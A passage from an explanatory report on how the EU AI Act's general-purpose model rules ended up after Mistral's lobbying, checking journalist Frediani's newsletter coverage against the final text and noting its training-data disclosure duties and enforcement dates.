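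Mistral also announced Mistral Large, a model meant to compete with GPT-4. Frediani noted that it was not open source, unlike some of the company's earlier models. She also asked Mistral's new chatbot, Le Chat, about a famous monument in Genoa, her home city. It answered in good Italian but included several false details and a link to the website of a municipality that does not exist. She presented this as a warning about language models in general, not Mistral in particular.

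### Did Mistral get everything it wanted?

Article 53 kept the duty to summarise training data and widened it from copyrighted material to training content in general. *The Economist*'s claim that the disclosure duties had gone was therefore wrong if it referred to this summary. In early 2024, Wikimedia Europe was already telling its volunteers that developers would have to summarise the copyrighted material they used.

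The Commission's later template for the summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, but not the exact mixture, and legislators intended it to protect trade secrets. The technical documentation also covers where the data came from, how the developer selected it, and how much computation the training took. OpenAI had withheld much of this information about GPT-4 a year earlier, to Frediani's annoyance. The Act lets the AI Office, but not the public, demand it.

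Zenner's "everything" was also an exaggeration. Mensch had argued in November that the law should regulate products, not models. The final text instead gave Mistral binding duties, which the Commission can enforce with fines as large as those for high-risk systems. Mistral still gained a lot compared with Parliament's position. For developers below the threshold, the final text dropped Parliament's requirements to bring in independent experts, reduce risks to democracy and register their models. It also gave open-source developers an exemption, but Mistral gave that up for Mistral Large, the model it launched alongside the Microsoft deal, by keeping the model closed.

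Frediani corrected neither statement. Describing the anger in Parliament, she also wrote as fact that the Act had been amended to satisfy the demands of companies like Mistral. That fairly describes the direction in which the text had moved, but readers of N.182 could easily have concluded that no disclosure duty remained. She could have checked the text, which the governments had approved a month earlier and which was already circulating.

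### After the adoption

No issue from after the deal has been found in which Frediani judges the Act as a whole. The only reference to the model rules found from after the Act's entry into force is in the reading list of N.195, of 16 November 2024. There, in *Trump tech policy*, Frediani (2024) linked to the first draft of the code of practice and called it "a must" for people who work on AI governance, but did not say what she thought of its contents.

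DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2025) told companies to prepare for 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Developers whose models were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, including by fining developers and restricting the sale of their models.
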